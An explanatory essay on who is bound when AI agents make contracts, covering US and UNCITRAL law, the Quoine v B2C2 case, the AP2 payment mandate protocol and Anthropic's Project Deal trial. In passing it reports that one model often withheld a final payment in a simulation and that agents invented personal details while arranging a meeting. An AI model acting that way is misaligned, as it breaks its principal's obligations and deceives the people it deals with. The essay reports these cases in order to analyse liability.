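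## Who is bound when agents make a deal outside the laboratory?

If a customer's agent fails to pay a caterer, the caterer must pursue the customer. It has to show that the agents made a contract and that the contract binds the customer. Existing law makes both fairly easy to show in ordinary cases. But lawmakers and judges developed that law largely for simpler programs, and it is much less clear about what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

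### Deals that no person reviewed

In the United States, the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999 for states to adopt. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have done so, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

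The drafters had in mind cases such as a carmaker's computer ordering parts from a supplier's computer within preset limits. Their comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. The intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

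A principal therefore can't escape a contract just because she never read it. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. They are easy to determine from an order form with boxes for quantity and price. After a negotiation in free-form language, like the one on board 24 in CT-Bench, a court would have to work out which offer the other side accepted.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted in 2024, covers more of the problem. It has legal force only in countries that copy it into their own law. It expressly includes systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do.

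Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance on how to attribute an agent's message to a person. Without such an agreement, the message counts as the action of the person who uses the system to send it, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that only supplies the software is therefore unlikely to become the buyer, though the user may have a separate claim against it.

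Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach merely by saying that it used an automated system. So a customer whose agent withheld the last payment, as GPT-5.6 Sol often seems to have done in ContractSim, could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision.

UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Once a court has decided that a message was the customer's, other law determines what the customer owes, and also whether a party must disclose its identity. If an agent trades under a disposable name, a caterer may have a valid claim but not know whom to sue.

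### When one side has made a mistake

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a contract that two trading programs made at a price no person would have accepted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After changing some passwords in April 2017, it failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. Offers ran short, and the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

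The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few other offers to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its own terms, under which completed orders were irreversible. Quoine had argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers were mistaken and B2C2 had exploited the mistake. Nobody on either side had known about the trades before they happened, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and each trade. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept that price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

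The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he was not. He had added the price to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

They also held that the buyers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because it concerned how the exchange would work and not a term of the contract. They illustrated this with an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. A buyer who merely assumes that the oats are old has to take them, even if the seller notices the error. The buyer can get out of the contract if the seller knows the buyer thinks it promises old oats. By the same reasoning, a principal is bound when its agent overestimates what goods are worth, but may not be when the agent misunderstands the price.

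The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the court should ask what B2C2 would have understood if it had known about the trades as they happened. When B2C2 saw them the next morning, it recognised the problem immediately and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". No third party's interests prevented the trades from being reversed.

The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer's purpose could explain the price. A model's developer doesn't choose the price in a particular negotiation, and the principal may have asked only for a good deal. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should then count. A court could consider the principal's state of mind or the developer's. It could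 also read the agent's written reasoning, but treating that reasoning as a party's knowledge would be a large step, since both the American drafters and UNCITRAL regard the system as a tool with no will of its own. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this point but left the question to judges.

One part of the judgment is easier to apply to AI agents. The majority said that knowledge gained after the programming also counts if someone lets the program keep running to profit from a mistake. A principal who reads her agent's records and sees that it is exploiting a seller's error may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one who never read them.

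### An order the owner never approved

Suppose a café owner tells her agent to spend no more than $2,000 on coffee beans, enough for the 100 kilos she needs at $20 a kilo. Instead, her agent agrees with a roaster's agent to buy 300 kilos for $6,000. She can resell the extra 200 kilos for only $12 a kilo, so she loses $1,600 if she has to take them.

If her limit appeared only in a private prompt and the order looked normal to the roaster, she would probably bear the loss. Under the American Act, the agents can form a contract without her review. Under the Model Law, the order counts as hers even though she didn't expect it. She might recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, depending on her contract with that company.

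Rules about human representatives might not help the owner either. In common-law countries, an employee who ignores a private spending limit can still bind the employer if the employer has led the seller to believe the employee may place such orders. The Model Law leaves these rules in place but doesn't settle whether a software agent's instructions limit its authority in the same way. Either way, a limit the roaster can't see gives the owner little protection.

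Other facts could shift the loss to the roaster:

| Change to the facts | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She could not reasonably have expected the order, and the roaster knew or should have known that she didn't expect it | Roaster | Article 8 of the Model Law, which is optional, prevents the roaster from relying on the order |
| Her agent wrote $200 a kilo when it meant $20, and the roaster's owner noticed before the deal closed | Roaster | In Singapore, a known mistake about a basic term such as price makes the contract void |
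| She typed 300 instead of 100 into the roaster's automated order form, which gave her no chance to correct it | Roaster, if she promptly reports the error, returns the beans and has gained nothing from them | The American Act lets people undo their own errors when they deal with another party's program |

Article 8 may protect owners less than it seems to. Its first condition depends on what the owner could reasonably have expected, and anyone who uses a language model can expect it to do something odd now and then. If courts take that view, owners will find it harder to disown an agent's mistake as more people learn that agents make them.

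The American rule for typing errors wouldn't cover the original order, because her agent made the error. The drafters' comments leave agents' errors mainly to the general law of mistake. The rule still gives the roaster a reason to add a confirmation screen, since a person who had a chance to correct an error can't use the rule to cancel. When two agents confirm a deal with each other, as in CT-Bench, no person gets that chance.

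### Showing the seller what the buyer allowed

The café owner would have been safer if the roaster could have seen her limit. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, shows a seller the buyer's limit in a signed document called a mandate. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the checks. If the user won't be there to approve the final purchase, it works like this:

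1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user approves this on a trusted screen that no language model controls, for example with a fingerprint.
2. This creates two "open" mandates. One limits what the agent may buy, and the other limits how it may pay. Both name the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the price falls to, say, $95, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact checkout. A digital fingerprint of the checkout ties them to it, so nobody can change the price afterwards without the change showing.
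4. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's limits. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment in the same way before releasing them. Both must use ordinary code for this, because AP2 treats the agent itself as a possible attacker.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, which record whether they accepted or rejected the purchase.

If the merchant isn't sure it can supply what the user wants, it can require the user to come back and confirm. A user who is present throughout sees the final checkout and signs it directly.

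A $2,000 limit in the café owner's mandate should make her $6,000 order fail at the fourth step. If the roaster accepted the order anyway, the mandate would be strong evidence that the roaster should have known she didn't want it.

Together, the mandates and receipts can show what limits the user approved, what the merchant offered, which agent signed and whether the payment went through. The proof of consent is weaker when AP2 accepts a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the user's own, because it then relies on the provider's statement that the user agreed.

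In addition, a mandate protects the user only where software can check its limits. In another of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but someone has to define "close", perhaps as a list of seating areas. If the agent chooses the wrong areas and the user approves them without looking carefully, there will be a record that the user consented to them.

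The record can't make anyone keep a promise. A merchant that has signed the checkout and taken the money can still send the wrong shoes or none at all. The user then has good evidence for a refund claim, but AP2 leaves disputes for others to handle. It also doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. For the catering contract in ContractSim, AP2 could prove what the customer authorised and paid, but a caterer that had already delivered the food would still need another way to collect a missing last payment.

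### Real deals in one office

Project Deal, the trial at Anthropic's office, gave agents much broader authority than an AP2 mandate would. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent, and the participants had no further say until the market closed.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. Only one run counted, and participants didn't know which until they had filled in a survey about all four. In the run that counted, Opus 4.5, the stronger model, represented everybody, and the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items.

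Across the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker Haiku 4.5 did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 still preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

Participants exchanged goods after the real run. Two of them also went on a day out with a dog that their agents had arranged, although the agents had invented personal details, such as a recent house move, while arranging it. Anthropic does not report how many of the 186 deals people carried out. It also handled payment, by adjusting each person's $100 gift card for what they had bought and sold, so no buyer could take an item and refuse to pay.

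Section 14 has let programs form contracts for years, and UNCITRAL had adopted its Model Law well before the trial, so Anthropic goes too far in concluding that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The larger gaps concern mistakes, limits on an agent's authority and the cost of using the law. Hardly anyone would sue over a $12 item, so if it never arrives, the buyer depends much more on the marketplace or the card company than on a court.
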